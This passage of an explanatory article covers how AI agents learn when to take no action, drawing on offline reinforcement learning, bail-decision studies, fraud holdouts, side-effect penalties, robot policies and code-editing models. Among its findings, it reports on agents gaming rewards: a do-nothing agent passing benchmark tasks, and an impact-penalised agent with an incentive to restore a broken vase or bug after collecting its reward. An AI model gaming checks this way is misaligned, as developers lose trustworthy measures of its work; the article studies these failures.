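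The result then depends on how the team numbers its ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving reports alone looks as bad as possible. If the team subtracts 1 from every rating, making the scale run from −1 to 0, leaving reports alone looks perfect. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards this way in an experiment, policies trained with plain IPS became much worse. They also proved that unlimited data does not solve the problem. In their example, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but training can still select the bad policy if it chooses unlogged actions 60% of the time.

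The team could have prevented this by having the agent leave a random 2% of the reports alone, which would have given them about 200 rewards for inaction. The average of 200 independent ratings between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.5/√200, or 0.035, so the team would have a precise estimate of the average value of leaving a report alone. That average is only 0.26 here, because most reports are live. To discover that inaction is right for stale reports, the team would have to look separately at the 40 or so stale reports in the sample. The standard error for those is at most 0.08, so the team could still tell 0.9 from 0.4.

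### Why cautious methods keep patching

Offline reinforcement learning usually handles thin data with pessimism. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, illustrate this with a choice among actions, some of which the log records only a few times. A rarely recorded action may have a high average by luck, so a pessimistic algorithm estimates a range for each action's true value and picks the action whose range has the highest lower end. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same principle as subtracting a penalty that grows with uncertainty, and notes that the resulting policy avoids poorly covered actions even when their true value might be high.

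On stale reports, patching has an observed value of 0.4, and 2,000 records make that figure reliable. Leaving the report alone is worth 0.9, but no records show this, so its lower bound is 0. A pessimistic algorithm compares 0.4 with 0 and patches, which loses 0.5 on every stale report. The algorithm's guarantee still holds, because it only limits the loss to the gap between the best action's true value and that action's lower bound. Here that gap is 0.9, so the guarantee is almost worthless.

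Pessimism makes a policy stay close to the log. The policy will rarely intervene if the logged operator rarely did, and it will always patch if the logged agent always patched. An optimistic algorithm, which picks the action with the highest possible value, would try leaving a stale report alone because that might be worth 1. Optimism works when the agent can try an action and learn from the result. With a fixed log, the algorithm would recommend any untested action, including deleting the repository.

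A few records of inaction would be enough to change the pessimistic choice. If the agent had left six stale reports alone at random and they averaged 0.9, a standard 95% lower bound (from Hoeffding's inequality) would put the value of inaction at at least 0.40. The same bound for patching is 0.37.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested other ways of handling unlogged actions, and most of them would also keep the agent patching. One forbids any action the logging policy never took, which rules out the no-op. Assigning unlogged actions the lowest possible reward has much the same effect. The method they recommend limits how often the new policy may choose unlogged actions, so an agent with a limit of 5% could leave at most 5% of reports alone. They justify assuming the worst by arguing that companies avoid actions that annoy their users, so an action missing from the log is probably bad. That is reasonable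 for product recommendations, but records of code changes often lack no-ops because nobody recorded them, or because the agent learned from tasks that all needed a patch, and neither reason makes no-ops bad.

### How much of the log has to be inaction

Theorists measure coverage by comparing how often a policy would meet each combination of situation and action, d_π(s, a), with how often that combination occurs in the data, d_D(s, a). Jiang and Xie define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between them:

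C_π = max d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a).

The error bound for an estimate from n entries is proportional to √(C_π/n). If the agent patched everything, C_π is infinite for any policy that sometimes leaves a report alone. If the agent left a random 2% of reports alone, C_π is 50 for that kind of policy and about 1 for a policy that always patches. The team therefore needs about 50 times as many entries to get the same bound for the restrained policy as for the one that always patches.

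Early theory required the data to cover every policy the algorithm might consider. Jiang and Xie show that pessimism needs much less, because its result is guaranteed to be nearly as good as any single policy the data cover well. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that theorists have settled how much data this takes for methods that first learn a model of the environment. However, the guarantee is also weaker. *A Tutorial* (2025) points out that when the data cover only the policy that produced them, the goal has to change from finding the best policy to matching that one. For the log of 10,000 patches, this means matching an agent that patches everything.

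Restraint over several steps is harder to evaluate. Suppose a logged robot stayed still on 2% of its steps, chosen independently at random. It would stay still for a given five steps in a row only once in about 312 million attempts, and IPS would give that attempt a weight of about 312 million. Algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each situation can avoid such large weights because they combine records from different sequences that pass through the same situation.

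These algorithms need further assumptions about the values they learn. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that partial coverage can be too little for efficient learning, even if the algorithm's candidate value functions include the correct one and satisfy a standard consistency condition called Bellman completeness. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) divides a pessimistic policy's loss into the parts due to actions missing from the data, errors in the estimated values, and pessimism itself. In the bug-report example, the missing no-op alone accounts for a loss of 0.5 per stale report, however accurate the other estimates become.

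### The outcomes that judges never see

Courts have the same gap in their records. In much of the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the defendant would miss a court date. The court can check that prediction only if the judge releases the defendant. Similarly, lenders don't learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid their loans. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this problem and proposed a way to compare human decisions with a model's predictions despite it.

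In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied bail in New York City. Their data covered 758,027 release decisions from 2008 to 2013, of which they analysed 554,689 and kept the rest for a final check. Judges had released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear, based on age, current charge and criminal record.

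"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" could easily estimate the effect of jailing a defendant whom a judge had released, because that defendant's outcome was known and a jailed defendant cannot miss a court date by fleeing. Estimating the effect of releasing a defendant whom a judge had jailed required an outcome that did not exist, so the paper filled it in from released defendants with similar records. By this estimate, following the model's ranking would have cut missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by 41.8% with no more missed dates.

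The calculation assumes that jailed and released defendants with the same recorded details carry the same risk, but a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the record omits. The researchers therefore made a second comparison, using the model to choose whom to jail only from defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their outcomes are known. Strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants because cases went mostly to whoever was working that day. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants and had 18.7% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the defendants the model ranked riskiest among those the lenient judges released could have achieved the same reduction while raising the share jailed by only 6.3 points.

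This is good evidence that judges ranked defendants poorly. The estimates of 24.7% and 41.8% are less certain because they rely on filled-in outcomes, although Kleinberg and colleagues got similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed New York decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, Courthouse News reported.

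Both comparisons depend on judges having released many people. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some defendants may be ineligible for bail, so no judge's record shows how they would have behaved if released. The agent that patched everything resembles a court that jails everyone, which has no lenient judge and no released defendants to compare. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only when every kind of case has a real chance of producing an outcome and the recorded details explain which cases do. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) says every method of filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can verify.

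A software project might still have an equivalent of lenient judges. If maintainers take turns handling new reports and some close more reports with a patch than others, the team can learn what happens without a patch from the reports that less active maintainers left alone. The team would need to know who handled each report, and the turns must not depend on the reports' difficulty.

### Leaving some cases to chance

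A company that controls the system can create the missing outcomes itself. Stripe, a payment processor, uses a model to block online payments that look fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about Stripe's methods, Manapat describes a new model, trained a year after the first, that turned out much worse. The first model had blocked suspicious payments, so nobody knew which of them were really fraudulent, and the new model could not learn from them.

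The solution was to let a random 5% of the suspicious payments through. Each of these stands for 20 similar payments, so it gets a weight of 20 in both training and evaluation. In Manapat's invented example, the model flags 100,000 payments and lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 of those prove fraudulent. The flagged payments therefore include about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds go unflagged, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud.

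Deliberately accepting fraud is expensive, and Manapat describes a cheaper version in which payments with higher fraud scores are less likely to be let through. Borderline payments, from which the company can learn the most, often go through, while obvious frauds almost never do. Each payment's weight is one divided by its chance of going through.

A random holdout for a coding agent would leave a few reports alone even when the agent would otherwise patch them. At a rate of 2%, about 160 live bugs in the example would go unfixed, each lowering the reward by 0.7, while the 40 stale reports would each raise it by 0.5. The total reward would fall by about 1.3%. The team could reduce this loss by holding out mainly the reports where the agent is unsure whether the bug still exists, and by never holding out security faults. It would then learn nothing about leaving security faults alone, because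 none would be left alone.

The method relies on recording the true probabilities and waiting long enough for the outcomes. Stripe waits about 60 days for cardholders to notice and dispute a payment. A user whose bug report gets no patch may stop using the program, and a maintainer who sees no further complaints could wrongly rate the inaction highly.

### Putting a value on doing nothing

A developer can also choose a fixed reward, v, for the no-op. An agent then does best to patch only when it expects the patch to earn more than v. In the example, patches earn 0.8 on live reports and 0.4 on stale ones, so any v between 0.4 and 0.8 gives the right behaviour if the agent can tell the reports apart. If it cannot, it again does best to treat every report alike, patching everything if v is below 0.72, its average reward for a patch, and nothing if v is above it.

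The fixed value v works only if inaction is worth about the same everywhere, or at least if v falls on the correct side of the value of patching in each case. Leaving a spelling mistake alone does much less harm than leaving a fault that loses customers' data. A more careful choice of v would depend on what happens after the agent holds back. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes such a proposal by Kosoy, in which the agent can hand any step to a human and the reference value is the expected result of always handing over. Estimating that value requires records of the human's work, including the cases where the human also did nothing.

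A model could instead predict the reward of inaction from the logged rewards. Sachdeva and colleagues found that such predictions often worked well on an image-recognition dataset and a credit-card dataset, but did considerably worse when some input features were hidden from the model. Their logs contained the missing actions in other situations, whereas a log where nobody ever held back has no rewards for inaction that a model could learn from.

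### Running the program without the patch

Simulation can supply outcomes that a log lacks, if the simulator is accurate. Jiang and Xie note that this is difficult when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, because nobody can model people's reactions precisely. A program is much easier to reproduce. The repository stores the code as it stood when the report arrived, so a developer can restore it, apply no patch and run the tests. This takes one test run and measures the result of doing nothing about the same report that the agent answered with a patch.

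Builders of training sets who filter for fail-to-pass tests already run the tests on the unpatched program, and they discard candidates where no test fails. Some of those programs may have needed no change. A developer who wants to teach restraint could look for examples among the discarded candidates, though many will be real changes that the tests were too weak to detect.

Tests can only partly measure the value of inaction. A project's existing tests usually passed when the user found the bug, so they will pass on the unpatched program whether or not the bug is still there. The developer needs a test that triggers the reported fault, and if the bug has already been fixed, that test may have to come from the earlier fix. Some faults appear only on the user's machine or under heavy load. Tests also cannot measure whether old code has become harder to maintain or whether the user received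 an explanation. And when an agent sends an email or issues a refund, nobody can restore the earlier situation to see what would have happened if it had not acted.

An automatic check can miss the difference between a correct refusal and doing nothing. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, mainly compares the final state of a database with the correct state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In one airline task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that stops immediately leaves it unchanged too, so it passes without checking the ticket or answering the customer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent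 Benchmarks* (2026) also found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

A reward based on that check would teach inaction, but it would also reward an agent for ignoring its customers. Developers can easily find the tasks with this weakness by running an agent that does nothing. For those tasks, the reward should also depend on whether the agent looked up the relevant facts and gave the right reason for refusing. FixedBench has the same weakness, since an agent can produce the correct empty patch without checking the code.

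### Doing nothing as a baseline

Research on side effects uses inaction as a point of comparison. Instead of asking what a no-op would earn, it measures how far an action moves the world from where a no-op would leave it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced a penalty of this kind. The developer gives the agent its main reward R and a set of other goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could go on to earn for that goal after taking action a in situation s. If ∅ stands for the no-op, the penalty is

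Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises R − λ × Penalty/Scale, where Scale is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, so it incurs a larger penalty than a step across an empty floor. The developer does not have to list vases as things to protect.

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds with randomly generated goals. An ordinary learning agent took the shortest path, pushed a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it, and bumped into a person. An agent that used the penalty and planned several steps ahead avoided the side effects in all five worlds. Results depended heavily on the baseline, the state of the world that the agent compares its effects with.

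| Baseline | Behaviour it can cause |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent stops a pallet that was already moving, because the movement counts as a change |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break |
| The world as it would be if the agent did nothing from now on | The agent opens a door on its way to the shop and has no reason to close it again |

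The first two results come from experiments by Turner and colleagues, who recommend the third baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the door example, in which wind from the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for this when it opens the door, even if it later closes the door. A coding agent with the second baseline would have a similar incentive to put a bug back after collecting the reward for fixing it, because the repaired program differs from the one that would exist without the agent.

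Doing nothing can also be dangerous. For an agent driving a car on a motorway, it means letting go of the wheel, which is a poor standard of safety. Lindner and colleagues also warn that in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, every action differs greatly from inaction. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, and a weak one allows harmful side effects. The penalty's strength matters even in the simple grid worlds, where reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any other goal. The penalty therefore equalled its scale, λ, and the final reward was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

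The penalty does not supply the missing reward for inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that these methods use the baseline to measure impact, not to define good performance. A needless patch that earns 0.4 will still look worthwhile if its penalty is below 0.4. To calculate the penalty, the agent must also know what would follow from a no-op. In the grid worlds, agents learned this by standing still and watching, or had a perfect model of the world. An agent trained only on a log of patches has neither that experience nor such a model, so it doesn't know Qᵢ(s, ∅) or the reward for leaving the report alone.

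## What do robots learn when motionless steps are removed from demonstrations?

Unlike merged patches, robot recordings contain many motionless steps until developers filter them out, so they show how records of inaction affect what a policy learns. Policies often freeze when trained on recordings that include these steps, but those trained only on movement start moving even without a request.

### How a policy learns from recorded movement

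A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images, the robot arm's current position and a written instruction, and outputs movements. Many predict a short run of movements at once, called an action chunk. Developers train these policies by behaviour cloning. An operator steers the arm through a task, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the recording stops when the bowl is on the plate. Each moment of the recording becomes a training example, with the images and instruction as input and the operator's next movements as the correct output.

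As Jang and colleagues point out, a recorded demonstration begins with an instruction and ends with the task complete. It never shows a robot waiting for an instruction or receiving one it cannot carry out, so the operator's pauses are the only examples of the robot staying still.

The freezing that led developers to delete these pauses can start from a single step. *OpenVLA* reports that every demonstration in BridgeData V2, a robot dataset, began with a step whose recorded movement was zero. The recording continued to the second step anyway, but a robot that copies the first step stays where it is, so the next camera image looks the same and the policy outputs zero again. A model trained on the original data often froze, and dropping the first step from each demonstration fixed most of the problem.

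The team could not retrain RT-2-X, a proprietary model with the same fault. Its most likely action was often to stay still, so they had it take its second most likely action at every step. The robot then performed much better, which suggests that the model had learned the tasks but was held back by the stillness it had copied.

For LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, the team deleted every step in which the arm barely moved and the gripper did not change. *VLA-OS* (2025) adopted the same filter. *MoMaGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar one because its operators had trouble judging depth in a simulator and hesitated before grasping things. One of its policies received only the current state and another only two steps of history, so neither could detect that it had already waited long enough.

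These filters measure only the size of the movement. An operator who waits for someone's hand to move out of the way produces the same near-zero steps as one who hesitates, so the filters delete both pauses.

### Six policies without an instruction

Jang and colleagues tested how six trained policies from five model families behave when there is nothing to do. They used one simulated LIBERO kitchen, where the robot can perform ten tasks with the same set of objects. They ran each of 200 starting arrangements with different instructions, keeping the objects' positions and the random seeds the same, so any difference in behaviour on the same arrangement came from the instruction.

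The usual score in this kitchen measures only whether the robot completed the requested task, so a robot that stays still and one that does a different task both score zero. Jang and colleagues instead checked after every step whether any of the ten tasks was complete. They counted a robot as not having started only if it completed nothing, touched nothing and kept the end of its arm within 5 cm of where it began.

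With an empty instruction, all six policies started in all 200 episodes. Five of them often completed a task that nobody had requested.

| Policy | Requested task completed, normal instruction | Some task completed, empty instruction | Most common task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the researchers | 92.5% | 63.0% | Put the wine bottle on the rack |
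| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% | Put the bowl on the cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | Turn on the stove |

With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed some task in 94.0% of episodes, but the usual score would have hidden most of this. Each starting arrangement belongs to one of the ten tasks, and the score counts only that task, which π0.5 completed 9.0% of the time. Someone who saw only the 9.0% figure might think the robot had mostly done nothing.

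SmolVLA's 2.5% is not a sign of restraint either, because its gripper went to the stove first in 198 of the 200 episodes. It was the weakest policy on normal instructions, so it may have lacked the skill to finish what it started.

The instructions "do something" and "xxx" also failed to keep any robot still. The policies differed in which tasks they performed most often, although the kitchen was the same, so these differences came from the models and their training. All these results come from one simulated kitchen with no dangerous tasks, so they measure how often the robots acted unasked, not how much harm they would do.

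### Requests that the robot cannot carry out

When the instruction named a different task from the one the arrangement belonged to, the two GR00T policies completed the named task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes, so they were clearly responding to the words. But they also started every time the instruction was impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and completed one of the ten ordinary tasks in 61.0% and 73.0% of these episodes.

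Requests for missing objects had the same effect. When told, for example, to pick up a banana in a kitchen without one, the researchers' own version of GR00T started acting in every episode and completed some other task in 63.5% of them. Jang and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects the task but does not control whether the robot starts acting. They base this on two policies with the same architecture.

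A simple safeguard would block the arm whenever the instruction is empty. That may be enough if an operator types and confirms every command. But a robot that listens through a microphone can pick up a fragment of somebody else's conversation, which the safeguard would not block. It would not block an impossible request either.

### Three attempts to keep the arm still

The researchers' simplest remedy was to put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. The arm still moved in every episode. Three policies completed more unrequested tasks with the sentence than without it, and SmolVLA's success on normal instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies seem to have treated the sentence as part of a task description rather than as a condition. Coding agents responded much better when Gloaguen and colleagues told them to change nothing if the bug was absent. One likely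 reason is that the agents' language models had learned to follow many kinds of instruction, whereas these robot policies had learned from task descriptions.

A second remedy, which the researchers call a gate, checks whether the instruction changes the policy's actions. Before the robot moves, a program runs the policy twice on the same image, once with the given instruction and once with an empty one, and compares the two action chunks. If the difference is below a threshold, the program holds the arm still for the whole episode. To set the threshold, the researchers repeated the same instruction with different random noise, measured how much the chunks varied, and chose the value that 95% of these differences stayed below. For their version of GR00T, it was 1.18. "Do something" typically produced a difference of 0.23 from the empty instruction, and a real task produced 2.67.

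The gate worked well for five of the six policies, holding the arm still in at least 96% of episodes with an empty or meaningless instruction and wrongly blocking at most 5% of real instructions. With π0.5, it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of episodes with "xxx". The blocked instructions were mostly for three tasks, including the one that π0.5 most often performed with no instruction. This points to a weakness in the method. If a policy would put the bowl on the plate anyway, asking it to do so changes little, so the gate blocks the request as if it were empty.

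The comparison is also useful only at the start. By step 75, the researchers' GR00T policy moved so similarly under different instructions that 94.6% of the differences fell below the threshold. A gate running then would stop the robot partway through requested tasks. The researchers did not test the gate on impossible requests. It would probably let many of them through, because it checks whether the words change the movement, not whether the robot can do what they describe.

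The third remedy was to add the missing examples to the training data. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on 200 demonstrations with the motionless steps already removed. During training, each sample had a 15% chance of having its instruction replaced with an empty one, a neutral sentence or random letters, in which case the correct output was to hold still. They trained three models this way, differing only in random seed, and compared them with the GR00T version in the table above, which was trained identically but with every instruction left in place.

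In 1,800 episodes where the instruction was either empty, "do something" or "xxx", the three models never completed a task and almost never touched anything. The comparison model completed a task in 60.5% to 63.0% of these episodes. Success on normal instructions hardly changed. The models had more trouble keeping the arm in place, and the results depended heavily on the seed. The ranges below cover these three inputs and a set of neutral sentences that were new to the models.

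| Training seed | Requested task completed, normal instruction | Arm stayed within 5 cm, no task given | Median of the arm's largest drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 87.5–100% | 2.6–3.4 cm |
| 1 | 91.5% | 1.0–57.0% | 4.8–8.1 cm |
| 2 | 94.0% | 25.0–81.0% | 4.3–5.4 cm |

The models had learned to output very small movements rather than zero, and these added up over a 300-step episode. An average of less than 0.2 mm per step in one direction is enough to move the arm more than 5 cm. Three training runs are too few to tell how often this kind of fine-tuning would produce a model as still as the one with seed 0.

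Fine-tuning did not help with requests for missing objects. All three models started acting in every such episode and completed some task in 66% to 70% of them, slightly more than the comparison model's 63.5%. They had learned to recognise text that does not look like a task, but a request for an absent banana looks like a task, and no training sample had paired such a request with staying still.

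### Robots that never start

Cowling's *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes the opposite failure on a real, low-cost robot arm. The task was to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds and ignore two red balls. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. The recordings began a median of 2.8 seconds before the operator moved. After the first models trained with one method, Diffusion Policy, failed to start, Cowling trimmed this idle period from a copy of the data and trained that method again.

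| Policy | Idle start in the training data | Length of each predicted chunk | Episodes in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Kept | 3.3 seconds | 0 of 300 |
| π0.5 | Kept | 1.7 seconds | 0 of 310 |
| SmolVLA | Kept | 1.7 seconds | 94 of 200 |
| Diffusion Policy | Kept | 1.6 seconds | 106 of 110 |
| Diffusion Policy | Trimmed | 1.6 seconds | 15 of 150 |

Trimming also raised Diffusion Policy's successes from 3 in 110 episodes to 49 in 150. The robot still failed to start in 15 episodes, nine of them with models trained on only 12 demonstrations.

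Cowling tested most of the trimmed and untrimmed models on different days, so the equipment might also have changed. To check, Cowling retrained one untrimmed model and ran it alongside the trimmed ones, and it started in only 1 of 10 episodes. The tests took place in about half the light of the demonstrations, and in brighter light five untrimmed models started in 16 of 50 episodes instead of 2 of 50. Two other untrimmed models, retrained with a setting that averages the model's weights over training, started in 12 of 20. Motionless steps at the start of demonstrations therefore do not always make this kind of policy freeze, but trimming them helped far more than brighter light did.

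The length of the predicted chunk may explain part of the pattern. At 30 steps per second, an idle start of 2.8 seconds lasts 84 steps. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps at a time, so during the first 36 steps of a typical demonstration, the correct prediction is to stay still for all 48. ACT predicts 100 steps, which usually include the operator's first movement. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced the method, argued that predicting sequences protects a policy from copying pauses, whereas policies that predict one step at a time often get stuck. Cowling suggests that this protection may fail when the pause is longer than the sequence. But π0.5 predicts only 50 steps and never froze, so chunk length cannot be the whole explanation.

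Copying the pauses in the demonstrations doesn't fully explain why the robot stays still, even for Diffusion Policy. The robot carries out 24 of the 48 predicted steps before it predicts again. If an idle period lasts 84 steps, the operator starts moving within 24 steps of a randomly chosen idle moment about 29% of the time. A policy that reproduced this proportion would usually start moving within a few seconds, but the trained models stayed still far more often than the operator did in the demonstrations.

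SmolVLA's freezing also varied with the random seed. Of four models trained on all 200 demonstrations, one started in every episode and another failed to start in 8 of 10. Models trained on 50 or more demonstrations succeeded in about two thirds of the episodes in which they started, but their overall success rate was much lower because so many episodes ended without any movement. SmolVLA moved in every episode of the kitchen tests, with different training and a different robot, so neither freezing nor moving is a fixed trait of the model.

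### Pauses that belong to the skill

Deleting pauses can also remove useful information. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) studied robots that get stuck partway through a task. In simulated two-armed tasks, 84.9% of their main policy's failed episodes contained idling. Filtering out small movements and letting the robot carry out more steps before it looked again cut this share to 3.5%. But the filtered policies often completed fewer tasks, even after extensive tuning. Operators slow down before a difficult step such as grasping a glass, so these small movements are probably part of doing the step precisely.

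Chen and colleagues therefore left the small movements in. When the robot got stuck, a program nudged the arm back towards its starting position and let the policy continue. This raised the success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points in simulation and by 15 to 35 points on a real robot hand plugging in a connector, though the real robot had only 20 trials per method. The real robot's training data contained no pauses, yet 90% of its failures involved idling, so cleaning the demonstrations will not prevent every freeze. The researchers attribute the idling partly to differences between the simulator where the robot learned and the real world.

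The nudge is based on the assumption that a robot at rest has a task to finish, so a robot that was correctly waiting for someone to move their hand would get it too.

### When a motionless step teaches restraint

The idle steps that made Diffusion Policy freeze and the hold-still samples that made GR00T more restrained had the same correct output, staying still, but different inputs. In Cowling's demonstrations, the balls, the arm and the task were the same while the operator waited as when the operator started moving. Nothing in the images explained the wait, so the policy learned to stay still when it should have started. In the fine-tuning by Jang and colleagues, stillness always came with an empty or meaningless instruction, and movement with a real task. The model could learn when to move, and it kept its ordinary skills.

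Leaving the pauses in LIBERO's demonstrations would probably not have stopped the robots from acting unasked. The operator paused only while carrying out a valid instruction, so the robots could not have learned from those pauses that an empty instruction means staying still. Nobody has yet tested this directly by training the same policy with and without the pauses and then giving each version an empty instruction.

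The training data also has to vary whether there is a reason to stay still. When someone asks for a banana and there is none, the image and the sentence together show that the robot should not start. The fine-tuned models received this information but never had to use it in training, because every object requested in their training data was present. A developer could add requests for missing objects and make stillness the correct output. The data would also need the same requests with the object present and the robot fetching it, or the model might learn to stay still whenever a sentence mentions a banana. Jang and colleagues propose going further, with a model that, before acting, states what it is about to do and whether to start, but they have not built one.

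The same condition applies in software to the no-edit samples used to train code editors and to identity pairs in code repair, where the correct output is the same as the input. For example, an empty patch for a stale bug report teaches restraint only if the model also sees the repaired code.

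## How did code editors learn when to suggest nothing?

Code editors such as Visual Studio Code, Cursor and Zed now include models that predict a programmer's next change, a feature that GitHub calls next-edit suggestion. For example, if a programmer adds a field to a class, the model may propose a matching change to the function that fills in the fields. The model runs after each keystroke or cursor movement and shows either a proposal or nothing. The programmer can press Tab to accept a proposal or Escape to reject it, or ignore it and keep typing.

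Showing no suggestion is a no-op, and it is often the right choice, because a poor suggestion interrupts the programmer and it is sometimes impossible to predict from the code what the programmer will do next. Cursor's model alone handles over 400 million requests a day, so companies have far more data on this decision than robotics researchers have on when to keep a robot arm still.

### Why a record of changes produced a cautious model

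GitHub's first model, trained on pull requests, acted too rarely. It often did nothing, rarely changed unfinished code or the line the user was typing, and performed worse than a language model without the extra training. This result contradicts the simple prediction that a policy cloned only from records of changes will act too often, like the one in the example of 100 bug reports.

GitHub lists what the pull requests lacked but does not explain why this made the model cautious. A plausible inference is that the model saw different input in use than in training, unlike the policy in the bug-report example, which sees bug reports in both. Pull requests contain finished code before and after a change, whereas code in an editor often includes half-typed lines, and the model had never seen anyone complete one. Most of the lines it saw in training were also unchanged. If a pull request alters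 two lines in a 40-line passage, the model sees 38 lines left as they were. A model given unfamiliar input may fall back on copying it, and copying every line is a no-op. GitHub could test this by cutting off lines in the pull-request data at random points and retraining the model.

Zed, which makes another editor, also found that finished code was a poor guide to editing. According to Zed's *how we developed zeta2*, its team first built training examples from commits and had a language model reconstruct the order of the edits. These reconstructions lacked the typos and second thoughts of real work, so Zed switched to editing traces from users who had agreed to share them.

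But Zed's model then made the opposite mistake with unfinished code, sometimes proposing to delete the few characters a user had just typed. It had learned from the predictions of a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which treated half-typed code as something to clean up. The team rewrote Sonnet's instructions so that it would treat the latest typing as intentional. According to *How We Built Zeta2* (Kunkle, 2026), an automatic check now also looks for predictions that undo what the user just typed, and another model repairs them before training.

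### Examples of leaving the code alone

GitHub replaced the pull requests with recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company. A small, selective set of recordings worked better than a larger, less selective one. Supervised fine-tuning on this data produced GitHub's first model that beat the untrained ones. After the launch in February 2025, some users complained of too many suggestions. In response, GitHub added more no-edit samples and adjusted the threshold for showing a suggestion.

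GitHub also added a reinforcement learning stage, because supervised fine-tuning can show a model good suggestions but not what makes a suggestion bad. A large reasoning model grades each suggestion against written criteria, including whether the proposed change is easy to read. This grading doesn't require a record of what the programmer did next, so GitHub could train on much more code.

The table compares three releases in 2025 with the model each replaced, in tests that gave some users the new model and others the old one. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that both are relative changes and that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accepted.

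| Release | Users hid suggestions | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | −17.5% | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −20.0% | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −25.6% | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub designed the May model to make fewer suggestions. It showed almost a fifth fewer, yet users accepted about as many as before. In November the acceptance rate rose again, but the number of accepted suggestions fell slightly. GitHub changed several things between releases, including the prompts and the length of the model's responses, so these results do not isolate the effect of the no-edit samples.

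*NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a next-edit system that serves over 20,000 developers at the Chinese company Ant Group. The researchers started with recorded edits and had a language model judge whether each edit followed from the ones before it. They kept the edits that did as examples of what to suggest, and changed the correct answer to "no edit" for the rest, because nobody could have predicted them. This gave them examples of inaction from a record that contained only actions. The method works because the developer and the assistant know different things. The developer was right to make these edits, but an assistant that could not foresee them should have suggested nothing.

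Chen and colleagues then varied the share of no-edit samples in the training data from 10% to 60%. The model correctly left the code alone in 89.1% of the test cases that needed no edit at the 10% setting, and in 96.5% at the 60% setting. However, the proportion of needed edits it predicted exactly fell from 22.1% to 17.3%. The team chose to make 20% of the training data no-edit samples.

A separate model in the same system predicts either where the programmer will edit next or that they will stay where they are. Chen and colleagues tested it on 2,000 cases of each outcome across four programming languages.

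| Model | Correct location when the programmer moved | Correctly predicted no move |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4, not trained for the task | 67.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, not trained for the task | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning | 72.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning as well | 75.6% | 81.6% |

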